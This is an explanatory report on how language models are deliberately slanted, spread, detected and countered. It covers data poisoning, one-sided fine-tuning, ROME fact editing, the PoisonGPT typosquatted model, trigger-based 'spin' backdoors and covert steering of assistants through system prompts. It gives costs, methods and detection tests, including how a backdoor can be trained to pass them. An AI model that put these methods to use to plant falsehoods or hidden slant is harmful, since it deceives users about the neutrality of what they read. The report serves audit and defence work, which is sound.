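# Deliberately slanted language models: how they are built, spread through search and assistant products, detected and countered

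## What these campaigns are and how they reach people

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write. Most people use one through an assistant, a product that answers their questions with the model's output. AI answers in search engines count as assistants too. Someone who wants to spread a claim can slant an assistant's answers, or have a model write articles and posts that people read elsewhere, often without knowing that a model wrote them. Assistants already have a large enough audience to matter in politics. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that around 13% of eligible voters in the United Kingdom may have used conversational AI to inform their electoral choices.

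### Slant, falsehood and intent

The word "disinformation" fits badly here, though people tend to use it for all of this. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* sorts troublesome information by falseness and harm. Misinformation is false, but the person sharing it means no harm. Disinformation is false, and the person sharing it knows that and means harm. Malinformation is genuine information that someone shares to do harm, often by making private information public.

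All three terms describe pieces of information, whereas slant is a consistent tilt towards one side or claim across many answers. An assistant that reliably supplies one side's best facts and omits the other's can have a strong slant even if every sentence it produces is true, so checking its answers one by one for errors would not reveal the slant.

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, define an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience, whether the message is true or false and whoever sends it. This definition includes a campaign that spreads accurate statistics through invented people, but not a chatbot whose maker openly advertises its politics, even if its answers are bad.

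Much of the slant in language models is unintended. Ceron and colleagues sampled documents from the training data of three models and used other language models to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the documents from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, were labeled as leaning either way. In every dataset, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, by ratios from 1.66 to 6.29. The researchers then put 239 statements from European voting-advice tools to the models, in 72 versions each and 30 times per version, and compared the models' stances on eight policy issues with the stances in the data. The two were strongly correlated (r = 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation), and in most models the correlation was present before any later training. The comparison covers only eight issues, and a correlation does not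 prove that the data caused the stances. Still, a model could pick up this kind of slant from text collected from the web without anyone planning it.

*The Hidden Bias* (2025) defines political bias as the systematic alignment of a model's outputs with particular positions. Because this definition leaves out motive, it is right for measuring bias but not for accusing someone of slanting a model deliberately. Such an accusation needs evidence of intent, which the model's answers alone rarely provide.

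Some cases are hard to classify as deliberate or accidental. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that governments can shape what models produce by using their control of the media to influence the text that ends up in training data, which they call "institutional influence". A government that controls its newspapers this way certainly means to slant them, but it may not have had language models in mind.

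### One question on its way through an assistant

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "Did Donald Trump lose the 2020 election?" The answer starts to take shape long before the question arrives.

In pretraining, a developer trains a neural network to predict the next word in an immense amount of text, most of it from the web. Training automatically adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. The developer has the most influence at this stage because it chooses the text, but anyone who can get words onto a website the developer collects has a little influence too. Placing text there in order to change the model is called data poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies a modest form of it, in which an outsider adds material to ordinary websites that belong to other people. That material can affect the model only if it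 survives the software that extracts text from pages and the filters that remove poor-quality text.

Pretraining produces a general predictor of text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, makes it follow instructions and answer questions. Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, as Goldstein and colleagues explain, and more people can do it. The developer can fine-tune a model, and so can a customer whose supplier offers fine-tuning as a service. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter it, then anyone with the skills can fine-tune it. Developers also commonly have people rate answers and train the model towards the ones they prefer. *The Hidden Bias* identifies this step as another way for political bias to enter, so whoever writes the raters' instructions has some influence over that bias.

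Now the user types the question. The model does not receive it bare. As Dartmouth's *Understanding How GenAI Works* describes, the software wraps it in further instructions, the system prompt, which the operator writes and the model processes before the user's message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the document in which the maker of ChatGPT sets out how its models should behave, ranks everyone who might give an instruction:

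1. Root rules come only from the document itself, and nobody can override them.
2. System rules come from OpenAI.
3. Developer instructions come from businesses that build products on the model.
4. User instructions come from the person asking.
5. Guidelines are OpenAI's defaults, which context alone can override.
6. Web pages, quoted text and the output of other programs have no authority.

This is a target, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully meet it. Users typically see only their own messages and the replies, and may not know that a system or developer message exists. The company that runs the model and the business that built the product on it can therefore both slant the replies without the user seeing how.

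For a question like this one, many assistants also look up pages and base the answer on them, which is called retrieval. Cloudflare's *System prompt*, a technical guide for people who build such products, lists what the model then receives: the user's question, passages from the documents found, and the operator's instructions. The people who choose the sources and those who write the pages can both interfere at this step. OpenAI's rule that web pages have no authority helps against a page that contains a hidden command, but much less against one that makes false claims about the election, because the assistant fetched the page to use its claims.

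Finally, the model generates the answer one word or part of a word at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities. The same question therefore usually gets slightly different answers each time, so one strange answer is weak evidence of slant. The operator also controls what surrounds the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement as part of the system people use.

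### Four routes to the public

These openings combine into four routes, which differ in who acts and in who is able to intervene.

| Route | Actor | Whom the actor deceives, and about what | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) An owner slants its own assistant | The company that runs the assistant, or whoever controls that company | Users, about how even-handed the answers are | Regulators and courts; outside auditors can expose it |
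| (b) Someone passes on an altered model or a customised assistant | An activist, a developer or a business customer | Users, and sometimes developers who build on the model without knowing what is in it | The model-sharing site, app store or supplier; nobody, for copies already downloaded |
| (c) A campaign writes articles and posts with a model | A state, a political party, a contractor or a small group | Readers, about who is speaking and how many agree | The platforms that carry the posts; the model's provider, if the campaign uses a hosted model |
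| (d) Outsiders plant text for other people's assistants to pick up | Anyone who can publish on the web | The assistant's operator, and through it the users | The operator, whoever selects the training data, and the sites that host the text |

**An owner slants its own assistant.** An owner can act at every stage without anyone's permission. If it also owns a social network, it has a ready audience, as xAI does for its assistant Grok on X. Owners are restrained largely by their own promises. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise is valuable, but users cannot see these messages, so outsiders can only look for signs of a breach in the answers. OpenAI encourages business customers to follow the principles it sets for its own products, but does not require them to as long as they comply with its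 usage policies.

**Someone passes on an altered model or a customised assistant.** In August 2025 President Trump's social media company, a business customer of the answer engine Perplexity, used it to add a search tool to its network, Truth Social. For *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025), Axios reporters put seven questions, including one about the 2020 election, to both that tool and Perplexity's public website. The answers were mostly similar, but the sources did not overlap. Fox News was the most common or the only source for every answer on Truth Social, while the public version drew on Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico, among others.

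Perplexity told Axios that any limit on sources would have been set by the customer, and Trump's company did not reply. Seven questions on one day cannot establish intent, and similar answers do not prove a slant. But they do show how much a customer may be able to change without changing the model itself. Perplexity could forbid customers from limiting sources, but it sells the choice of sources as a feature.

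OpenAI's rules leave a comparable gap. They make objectivity a default that only an explicit instruction can override, and OpenAI argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps the change transparent. This is true when the user gives the instruction, but when a business gives it in a developer message, the user may not know about the change.

Downloaded models get even less supervision. Respectful Insolence's *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (2023), a hostile blog post, relays an announcement by Mike Adams of the website Natural News. Adams promised a free model on health, nutrition and natural medicine that people could run on their own computers, and presented it as a way around "Big Tech censorship". He was open about his involvement and the model's purpose. But somebody else can put a downloaded model into an app with a neutral name, and the app's users would have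 no way to tell who made the model or why.

Some campaigns use a language model to write their material, and the public sees only the output. If the model runs on a provider's computers rather than the campaign's own, the provider can see the requests and block the accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that wrote posts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI could see the accounts' requests, including instructions to hide any linguistic sign that the writers were Russian, and banned the accounts.

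The operation used the model for only a small part of its work. Of 36 articles sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere. Typical posts drew few views, although the related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Provider reports like this one cover only the operations the provider caught.

A campaign can avoid that scrutiny by running an open-weight model itself. CopyCop, a Russia-linked network of fake news sites, has done this. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) stresses that small models of this type run locally and without oversight. The provider cannot observe this use, which leaves detection to the platforms.

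Platforms routinely remove bot networks, but campaigns that use genuine accounts are harder to deal with because removing real citizens' posts raises questions of free speech. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which a central organiser sends real supporters AI-written messages, each in a different style, to post under their own names. Readers correctly think that a person posted the message, but are wrong about where it came from and how independent the posters are. The paper is conceptual, but it points to commercial products, among them LogiVote, which has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

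**Outsiders plant text.** They need no access to the model. The usual example is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. Outsiders cannot know whether an assistant will pick up their text, and the assistant's operator may not know when it has. The operator can drop a bad site from its search results within hours, but once text has influenced a model's weights, its effect is much harder to remove. A campaign may also plant text by accident. Kunst and colleagues warn that machine-written posts, once numerous enough, could enter the web collections that developers use to train later models.

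### The forecast of 2023

Goldstein and colleagues at OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown predicted much of this in January 2023, after a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021. They expected cheaper text to draw in more propagandists and strengthen firms that sell influence. They also expected messages to become more persuasive and harder to detect, since a model can vary its wording while crude bot networks repeat the same text. They predicted chatbots that would try to persuade people individually, and raised the possibility that someone might manipulate other people's innocuous chatbots.

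They had a small precedent. A researcher had fine-tuned a public model on posts from the forum 4chan, then posted more than 30,000 messages the model wrote there.

Their economic argument fits on one line. Let *L_h* be the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *L_r* the number of machine-written posts a person can review in an hour, and *p* the share of machine-written posts that are good enough to use. If running the model costs next to nothing, the machine is cheaper whenever

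*L_r* / *L_h* > 1 / *p*.

If one in five generated posts is usable, using a model saves time only if a reviewer can check more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. That is easy to do, and models have since improved a great deal.

The prediction about detection has been less accurate, at least for campaigns that use someone else's model. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI found the wider operation by starting from AI-generated posts.

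### Why it matters who is behind it

The 2023 forecast also proposed countermeasures, nearly all of them designed for a propagandist who comes from outside. Developers would restrict access to their models, platforms and AI providers would work together to identify machine-written content, and governments would control the hardware. Existing rules are also aimed at outsiders. Meta's 2018 definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour covers groups that work together "to mislead others about who they are or what they're doing". According to research that Kunst and colleagues cite, the company has since narrowed its attention to "adversarial threat actors". The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) included the word "foreign" in the term it put forward in *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021).

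These measures make sense against outsiders. OpenAI, for example, needed nobody's consent to ban the accounts behind the Burke Institute posts. But a trust-and-safety team can't ban the company's owner, who still decides what the system prompt contains and who enforces the rules, even if staff object, leak or resign. So an auditor who finds a slant in an assistant's answers has to work out who put it there before deciding whom to tell. The company's abuse team is the obvious first contact if outsiders were responsible, but if the company itself did it, the complaint belongs with a regulator or in public, because the abuse team works for the company.

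## What can be trained into a model, and what it costs

Researchers have published three main ways to slant a model by changing its weights. Fine-tuning on one-sided examples shifts the model's general outlook, while editing replaces a single stored fact. A model can also be trained to show a slant only when a trigger appears, such as a politician's name. This third method usually involves fine-tuning too, but it affects answers to different questions, and auditors have to look for it differently.

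| Method | What it changes | Published cost | Signs it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on one-sided examples | General outlook, including on topics absent from the examples | Under $300 in 2023; 50 to 200 examples in 2026 | Drift on unrelated topics, extreme answers to leading questions |
| Editing one fact | One claim about one subject | One calculated change to one matrix, repeated for each further claim | Contradictions when questions approach the claim indirectly |
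| Slant on a trigger | Answers about a chosen name or topic | Under a day on one graphics card, for a small model in 2021 | A jump in the output when a tester inserts the name |

Most of these experiments used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The prices have probably fallen since, but it is less certain that every effect carries over to the largest current models.

### Fine-tuning on one-sided examples

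A fine-tuning example consists of a question *x* and a desired answer made up of words *y_1*, *y_2* and so on. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = − Σ log P(*y_t* | *x*, *y_1* … *y_(t−1)*),

which adds up a penalty for each word of the answer that the model did not expect. A word to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a word to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Nothing in the formula refers to truth or balance. Two hundred answers in favour of tax cuts go through the same arithmetic as two hundred answers about bicycle repair.

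Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, because the training software keeps running averages for each weight it may change. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs less memory. It freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains only a small addition to it, called an adapter, which is the product of two thin matrices *B* and *A*. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of weights in an adapter as *r*(*n_in* + *n_out*), where *n_in* and *n_out* are the dimensions of *W* and *r*, the rank, is a small number that the developer picks.

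A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, so the adapter has 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as the full matrix. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports training 10,000 times fewer numbers and using a third of the memory. Memory falls by less because the frozen weights still have to be loaded. The finished model runs no slower than the original, so users won't notice a delay.

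One person with one machine can fine-tune a model to change its political stance. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes doing this to four models, on six topics each, using a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory.

The best-known example is RightWingGPT, an older model described in *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023). Rozado fine-tuned an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family on 354 right-leaning answers to political test questions and 224 longer answers, and enlarged the set with machine-made rephrasings of the questions. The computing cost less than $300, including trials and testing. RightWingGPT consistently gave right-of-centre answers on political tests that Rozado had kept out of the training.

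Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, repeated the exercise with far more text. LeftWingGPT was trained on 7.6 million tokens (words or parts of words) of journalism, book excerpts and machine-written answers, and a new RightWingGPT on 6.8 million. A third model, DepolarizingGPT, was trained on material meant to reconcile the two sides. All three ended up with roughly the political leanings Rozado intended. From the New World's *Towards a Sane Compromise on AI* gives OpenAI's price for fine-tuning the underlying model as $8 per million tokens. Rozado made two passes through the text, so at that price the left-wing model would have cost about $122 to train and the right-wing one about $109.

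Political questionnaires are an unreliable way to measure such a change. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that scores on one popular test shifted with the wording of the prompt and with fine-tuning in general, and that more political training text did not shift them differently. A changed score therefore does not prove that the political content changed it. Rozado's result is more convincing than most because the left and right models moved in opposite directions. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that they also mostly showed their intended leanings when writing free-form policy recommendations.

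Slanted training examples are easy to find. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024) describes a project that took right-leaning material from Truth Social and left-leaning material from political discussions on Reddit. A model owner that also has a social network already has such a collection. Precision is harder to achieve. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuned models represented the broad ideologies more clearly but still had trouble telling closely related positions apart.

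### How a narrow slant spreads

Rozado set out to change a model's politics broadly. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested the effect of training on examples that cover one subject and say nothing objectionable. They prepared 200 economics questions with two sets of answers in dry academic prose, one from a free-market viewpoint and one from the left. The answers named no parties or politicians, and both sets passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data.

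The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on one set or the other, then asked about subjects such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. A second model placed each answer on a left–right scale of length 1. On subjects outside the training data, the free-market model moved 0.186 to the right on average, and its counterpart 0.168 to the left. Judge models from three other companies gave nearly the same pattern, as did multiple-choice questions that needed no judge. The shifts were smaller on Google's open-weight Gemma 3, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

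Even material with no political purpose had this effect. Sixty-two answers on topics such as portfolio allocation and pricing, written with a free-market or a left-leaning tilt, produced about three quarters of the shift. Fifty answers in the style of a human-resources consultant that emphasized structural causes of workplace problems moved the model left by about 90% as much as the left-wing economics did. Economics answers that the researchers wrote to be balanced moved it slightly right. A broad slant is therefore poor evidence of intent, since a business customer may have fine-tuned the model only for use in its personnel department.

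The spread of a slant from one subject to others saves work for an actor who wants it, since a few hundred examples on one subject change answers on many. But the actor cannot easily choose where it stops, so a model meant to argue soberly for low taxes may also give extreme answers. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 leading questions to draw out hard-right views and 85 to draw out hard-left ones, and scored the answers for extremity from 0 to 1. The free-market model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on the hard-right questions and from 0.11 to 0.31 on the hard-left ones. The model trained on right-leaning business advice replied to one questioner that the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, "hit a nerve".

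The models mostly kept their general ability. Scores on a test of school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, except that a model trained on outright pseudoscience about food lost 16.2 points, so an ordinary capability benchmark would have missed nearly all of these models. Mixing an equal amount of generic assistant data into the training data only partly reduced the slant. The left-wing economics model kept about half its shift and remained slanted in all ten areas tested, while the right-wing one remained slanted in two.

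Researchers had already seen the effects of fine-tuning spread in this way with more alarming material, and call it emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure computer code, and it began to misbehave on questions unrelated to code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that others have since produced the effect with medical, financial and extreme-sports data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that it appears across model families and sizes, even with a single rank-1 adapter, which would have 8,192 trained numbers for the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix above.

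Researchers still disagree about why this happens. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the code alone could not have caused it. The 2026 paper proposes that fine-tuning strengthens a persona, a pattern of internal activity that the model already had. Blocking that pattern during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as high as 45.4%. Rival explanations emphasise the intent implied by the data, or properties of the training process.

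If the persona account is right, training a model on one-sided answers teaches it to imitate a kind of speaker, who may also hold views the trainer did not ask for. Graham and colleagues saw signs of this in a model trained on snobbish praise of classical music, which gave right-wing answers about transgender people and left-wing answers about the environment.

An auditor looking for such drift needs the original model for comparison. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that existing tests, run on a fine-tuned model alone, do not separate what fine-tuning caused from what was there before. Auditors can usually download the original if its weights are open, but outsiders may never have had access to the original version of a company's own assistant.

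### Editing one fact

Fine-tuning is a clumsy way to change a single claim. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They scrambled the model's internal representation of the subject so that it no longer gave the right answer, then restored internal signals one by one to see which brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts, an important group of the signals that did so was in the middle layers, as the model processed the end of the subject's name.

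Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one matrix *W* in those layers as a lookup table. A list of numbers *k*, the key, represents the subject, and multiplying it by *W* gives another list *v*, the value, which represents what the model recalls about it. Suppose an editor wants the key *k\** to return a new value *v\**, with as little disturbance as possible to everything else in the table. The best new matrix is

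*W_new* = *W* + Λ(C⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ.

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, taken from a sample of Wikipedia. Λ is the gap between the wanted value and the current one, *v\** − *Wk\**, scaled so that looking up *k\** now returns exactly *v\**. The added term is a single column multiplied by a single row, which is what "rank one" means. For any other subject with key *k*, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ*k*, a number that is close to zero when *k* has little in common with *k\** and larger when the two are similar. An edit can therefore also change the output for closely related subjects.

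Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion weights, using 2,000 false statements. After an edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the question. For neighbouring subjects, the true answer had the higher probability 78.9% of the time, down from 83.0% before the edit. Plain fine-tuning on the same statements made the false answer more likely than the true one in every case, but it reduced the figure for neighbouring subjects to 10.3%.

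ROME has limits that matter to a propagandist. It changes one fact at a time, though the same researchers later developed a method that changes many. Each edit works in only one direction, so changing what the model outputs about the Space Needle doesn't change what it outputs about Seattle's landmarks. The edited model also produces other false claims to fit the new one. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine.

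### PoisonGPT and the case against it

The paper on ROME warned that people could use direct editing to add misinformation. In July 2023, the French company Mithril Security did so as a demonstration. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe editing GPT-J to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon while answering other questions normally. They uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J. On ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points.

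Critics had good reason to be unimpressed. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) called it a "promotional stunt" because Mithril was using it to advertise a product that certifies where models come from. Hugging Face said the company had shown only how opaque training data are. The model was downloaded just over 40 times before the site disabled it, and its page had warned that it was not the real EleutherAI. Huynh himself told Vice that the consequences were minor and that most people who downloaded the model probably knew what it was.

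The benchmark result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ToxiGen is about toxic language and a false answer about the moon would hardly affect the score. Two later papers provide better evidence. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes inserting misinformation into an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model and testing it on four measures of general knowledge and reasoning. The version edited with ROME scored within 1.3 points of an unedited version that was given the misinformation in its prompt. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024) reports that edits worked on five models, particularly for common-sense falsehoods, and that a single biased edit could make a model less fair overall. Mithril was therefore right that a good benchmark score does not rule out a planted falsehood.

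A planted falsehood may not hold up in conversation. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims in a 70-billion-weight Llama model, then tested them with indirect questions. To test a false baking temperature, for example, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. They also had another model argue against each claim over four turns. When they planted claims by direct editing, using a newer method than ROME, the model often repeated one aspect of a claim but failed to apply the rest.

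Fine-tuning on machine-written documents that treated the claim as true had a much deeper effect. The model then used most of the claims in its reasoning and defended them in debate. This took 40,000 such documents for each claim, plus as many ordinary web pages, so it takes more work than a ROME edit. After a simpler version of the training, the model tended to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions, which would reveal that it had been altered.

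Blatant falsehoods stayed fragile even then. A model trained on a false law of gravity applied it to physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. The claim that Gagarin landed on the moon would probably be fragile too. The most durable claims were plausible ones about recent events, such as a country withdrawing its application to join an international bloc. These are also closer to what a political campaign would want to plant.

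Anyone who has the original of a public model can detect an edited copy by subtracting one set of weights from the other. After a single ROME edit, the difference is zero everywhere except in one matrix. Signed model files would help by letting a buyer check that a copy is genuine. Without the original, detection is harder. *Position* (2025) notes that existing detectors need a collection of known edits to learn from, which limits their use in practice. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* found that attempts to reverse an edit recovered some of the lost knowledge, but unreliably.

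### Slant that waits for a trigger

A campaign may want a model to slant its output only when a particular politician or company is mentioned, and to behave normally the rest of the time. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) describes models built to do this. Earlier hidden triggers, known as backdoors, made a model produce a fixed and usually wrong output. But a news article has many acceptable summaries, some kinder than others, and when the article contains the chosen name, the spun model tends to produce one with the intended slant.

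During training, a second model, such as one that rates text as positive or negative, scores the output, and the weights are adjusted based partly on that score. Training rewards the slant when the target's name is present and discourages it otherwise, while rewarding accurate summaries in both cases. The attacker needs no existing text that flatters the target, so the method would work for a politician nobody has written about yet. Each experiment ran on one graphics card, and the researchers aimed to keep every run under 24 hours.

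| Task and wanted slant | Outputs with the slant: original model | Outputs with the slant: altered model, name present | Quality: original model | Quality: altered model, name present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summary, positive | 41.2% | 65.3% | 41.7 | 40.2 |
| News summary, suggesting success | 14.6% | 43.4% | 41.7 | 38.8 |
| German–English translation, change of sentiment | 31.2% | 53.6% | 39.4 | 32.1 |
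| Continuing a text, positive | 48.3% | 94.4% | 26.3 | 29.4 |

The quality figures for summaries and translations measure overlap with human-written versions, so higher is better. The figures for text continuation measure how poorly the model predicts real text, so lower is better. When the name was absent, the positive summariser scored 40.3% on the slant, almost the same as the original.

Even with the name present, about a third of the summaries were not positive, partly because some news is too grim for a coherent cheerful summary. The gain varied widely with the name, from 8.4 percentage points for "David Attenborough" to 29.5 for "Mozilla", and also with the collection of articles. Quality fell most in translation, because changing one word in a short text can alter its meaning. Some outputs would have made a reader suspicious, such as a positive summary that said "a badass lion" had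 escaped from a national park.

The slant also weakened as it passed from one developer to the next. When the researchers fine-tuned the positive summariser further on clean data, as an unsuspecting customer might, its advantage over the original shrank from 24.1 percentage points to 3.6. Training a clean model on data that included the altered model's summaries passed on more of the slant, 12.5 points. A developer who buys training data should therefore check it as carefully as they would check a model.

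Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed detecting such a model by inserting candidate names into ordinary texts and measuring how far each name shifts the output. A name whose effect lies far outside the usual range counts as a likely trigger. The tester doesn't need access to the weights or to know which slant to expect. In a trial with 40 company names, the method identified the trigger, "Twitter", in all three altered models. It also gave "Facebook" a high score in one case, probably because the two names are similar in meaning. An attacker could train a model to pass this test, but doing so weakened the slant.

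An auditor will miss any trigger that is not on the list of candidates, and each name added to the list requires another run through all the test texts. This may be tolerable for political slant, because an auditor can write down a country's parties, leaders and disputed issues in an afternoon.

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, studied a case closer to today's assistants, in which the model's own builder is the attacker. They tried five methods on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, with abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI as topics, and had another model rate the answers for negativity from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13. The stronger version of the most effective method raised this to an average of 0.48, while the other methods averaged between 0.17 and 0.29. Attempts at flattery barely worked, and the best result was 0.10.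 General knowledge scores mostly stayed within 0.05 of the original model's 0.46.

Whether smears or praise are easier to train into a model seems to depend on how positive it already is. The chat model was already so polite about everything that it had little room to become more so. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's news summaries, where the original was positive only 41% of the time, positive slant gained 24.1 points and negative slant 14.8. An attacker who wants a polite assistant to favour one candidate may have more success making it ruder about the others, and an auditor who tests only for praise would miss that.

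Das and colleagues also tried two ways of removing the slant without knowing the trigger. One retrains the suspect model to make its internal activity steadier. The other compares the suspect model's word choices with a trusted model's during writing, and substitutes the trusted model's words where the suspect model gives its own an unusually high probability. Both reduced the slant, but the researchers found that removing it either substantially reduced the model's general ability or required a great deal of extra computing. An operator who doubts a downloaded model may do better to replace it with a copy from the original publisher.

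## Who can steer an assistant after training

The company that runs an assistant can slant its answers without retraining the model. It can rewrite the system prompt, filter questions and answers, choose which pages the model searches, and suggest questions for people to ask. A business customer such as Truth Social may control some of these too.

### Four ways to steer without training

| Method | Speed | Reach | How the operator undoes it | What outsiders see |
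|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes | Every answer in that product | Restores the old text | Nothing, unless the operator publishes it or the model repeats it |
| Answer filter | Minutes for a word list, longer for a trained filter | Only messages that match | Switches it off | Refusals, and sometimes an answer that vanishes |
| Choice of sources | Hours | Only answers that involve a search | Restores the old list | The pages cited, but not the pages left out |
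| Suggested questions | Minutes | People who click on them | Removes them | The questions themselves |

Elon Musk's company xAI shifted the political answers of its assistant, Grok, with a few lines of text in the system prompt. New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the prompts that xAI had used on different dates. By 11 July 2025, more than half the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, and about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (New York Times, quoted in FlowingData 2025). According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right*, a version for businesses that ran without xAI's editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers.

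A filter can block a question before the model receives it, or replace an answer before the user reads it. It slants a product if, for example, it blocks criticism of one leader but allows criticism of another. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin but only 19% of English ones. Outsiders could not tell from the refusals whether a filter caused them, because training or a system prompt can have the same effect.

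The choice of sources can matter as much as the prompt. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, with web search on, whom to vote for in 479 American races. It asked three times per race and requested one name without hedging. In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) calculated the totals from the published data. When the models named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97.4% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 91.7% of the time.

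When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 races, while GPT did so in only 43. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) describes a smaller test of 30 races, also without search. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them. Grok refused in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. With search on, 39% of Grok's answers drew on a Christian conservative voter guide and 23% on the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group.

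Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, who led the study, concludes that GPT's preference is in its weights and that Grok's depends on the sources it finds. The claim about Grok is less certain, because a model that refuses to choose does not reveal a preference. The results also show no sign that xAI picked the sources to help Republicans. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the consumer apps refused the same question and that OpenAI said the test does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

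An operator may also misjudge which way a source will slant an assistant's answers. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models invented voter profiles and asked which party each voter should choose in a Japanese election, collecting 36,300 answers. Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI) reports that adding a search of X made the recommendations more left-leaning. The researchers had expected the opposite, based on debate on X in the United States.

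A company that owns an assistant can also write the sources that assistants cite. xAI's language model writes the company's encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares how Grokipedia and Wikipedia report that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed an abortion ban. Wikipedia states the fact, while Grokipedia first calls DeWine "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A program that classifies political text rated Wikipedia's sentence as very unlikely to come from a supporter of conservatives and Grokipedia's as almost certain to. If other companies' assistants cite such articles, xAI's choices can affect answers in products it does not run.

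Suggested questions influence what people ask. "Why has crime risen under this mayor?" contains the claim that crime has risen, and a user who clicks on it may absorb that claim even if the answer is fair. Outsiders can read these questions, so they are a poor choice for an operator who wants to hide a slant.

### Grok, February to July 2025

Grok replies publicly when people on X mention it, so other users can see its mistakes. Three of those mistakes in 2025 led xAI to issue explanations.

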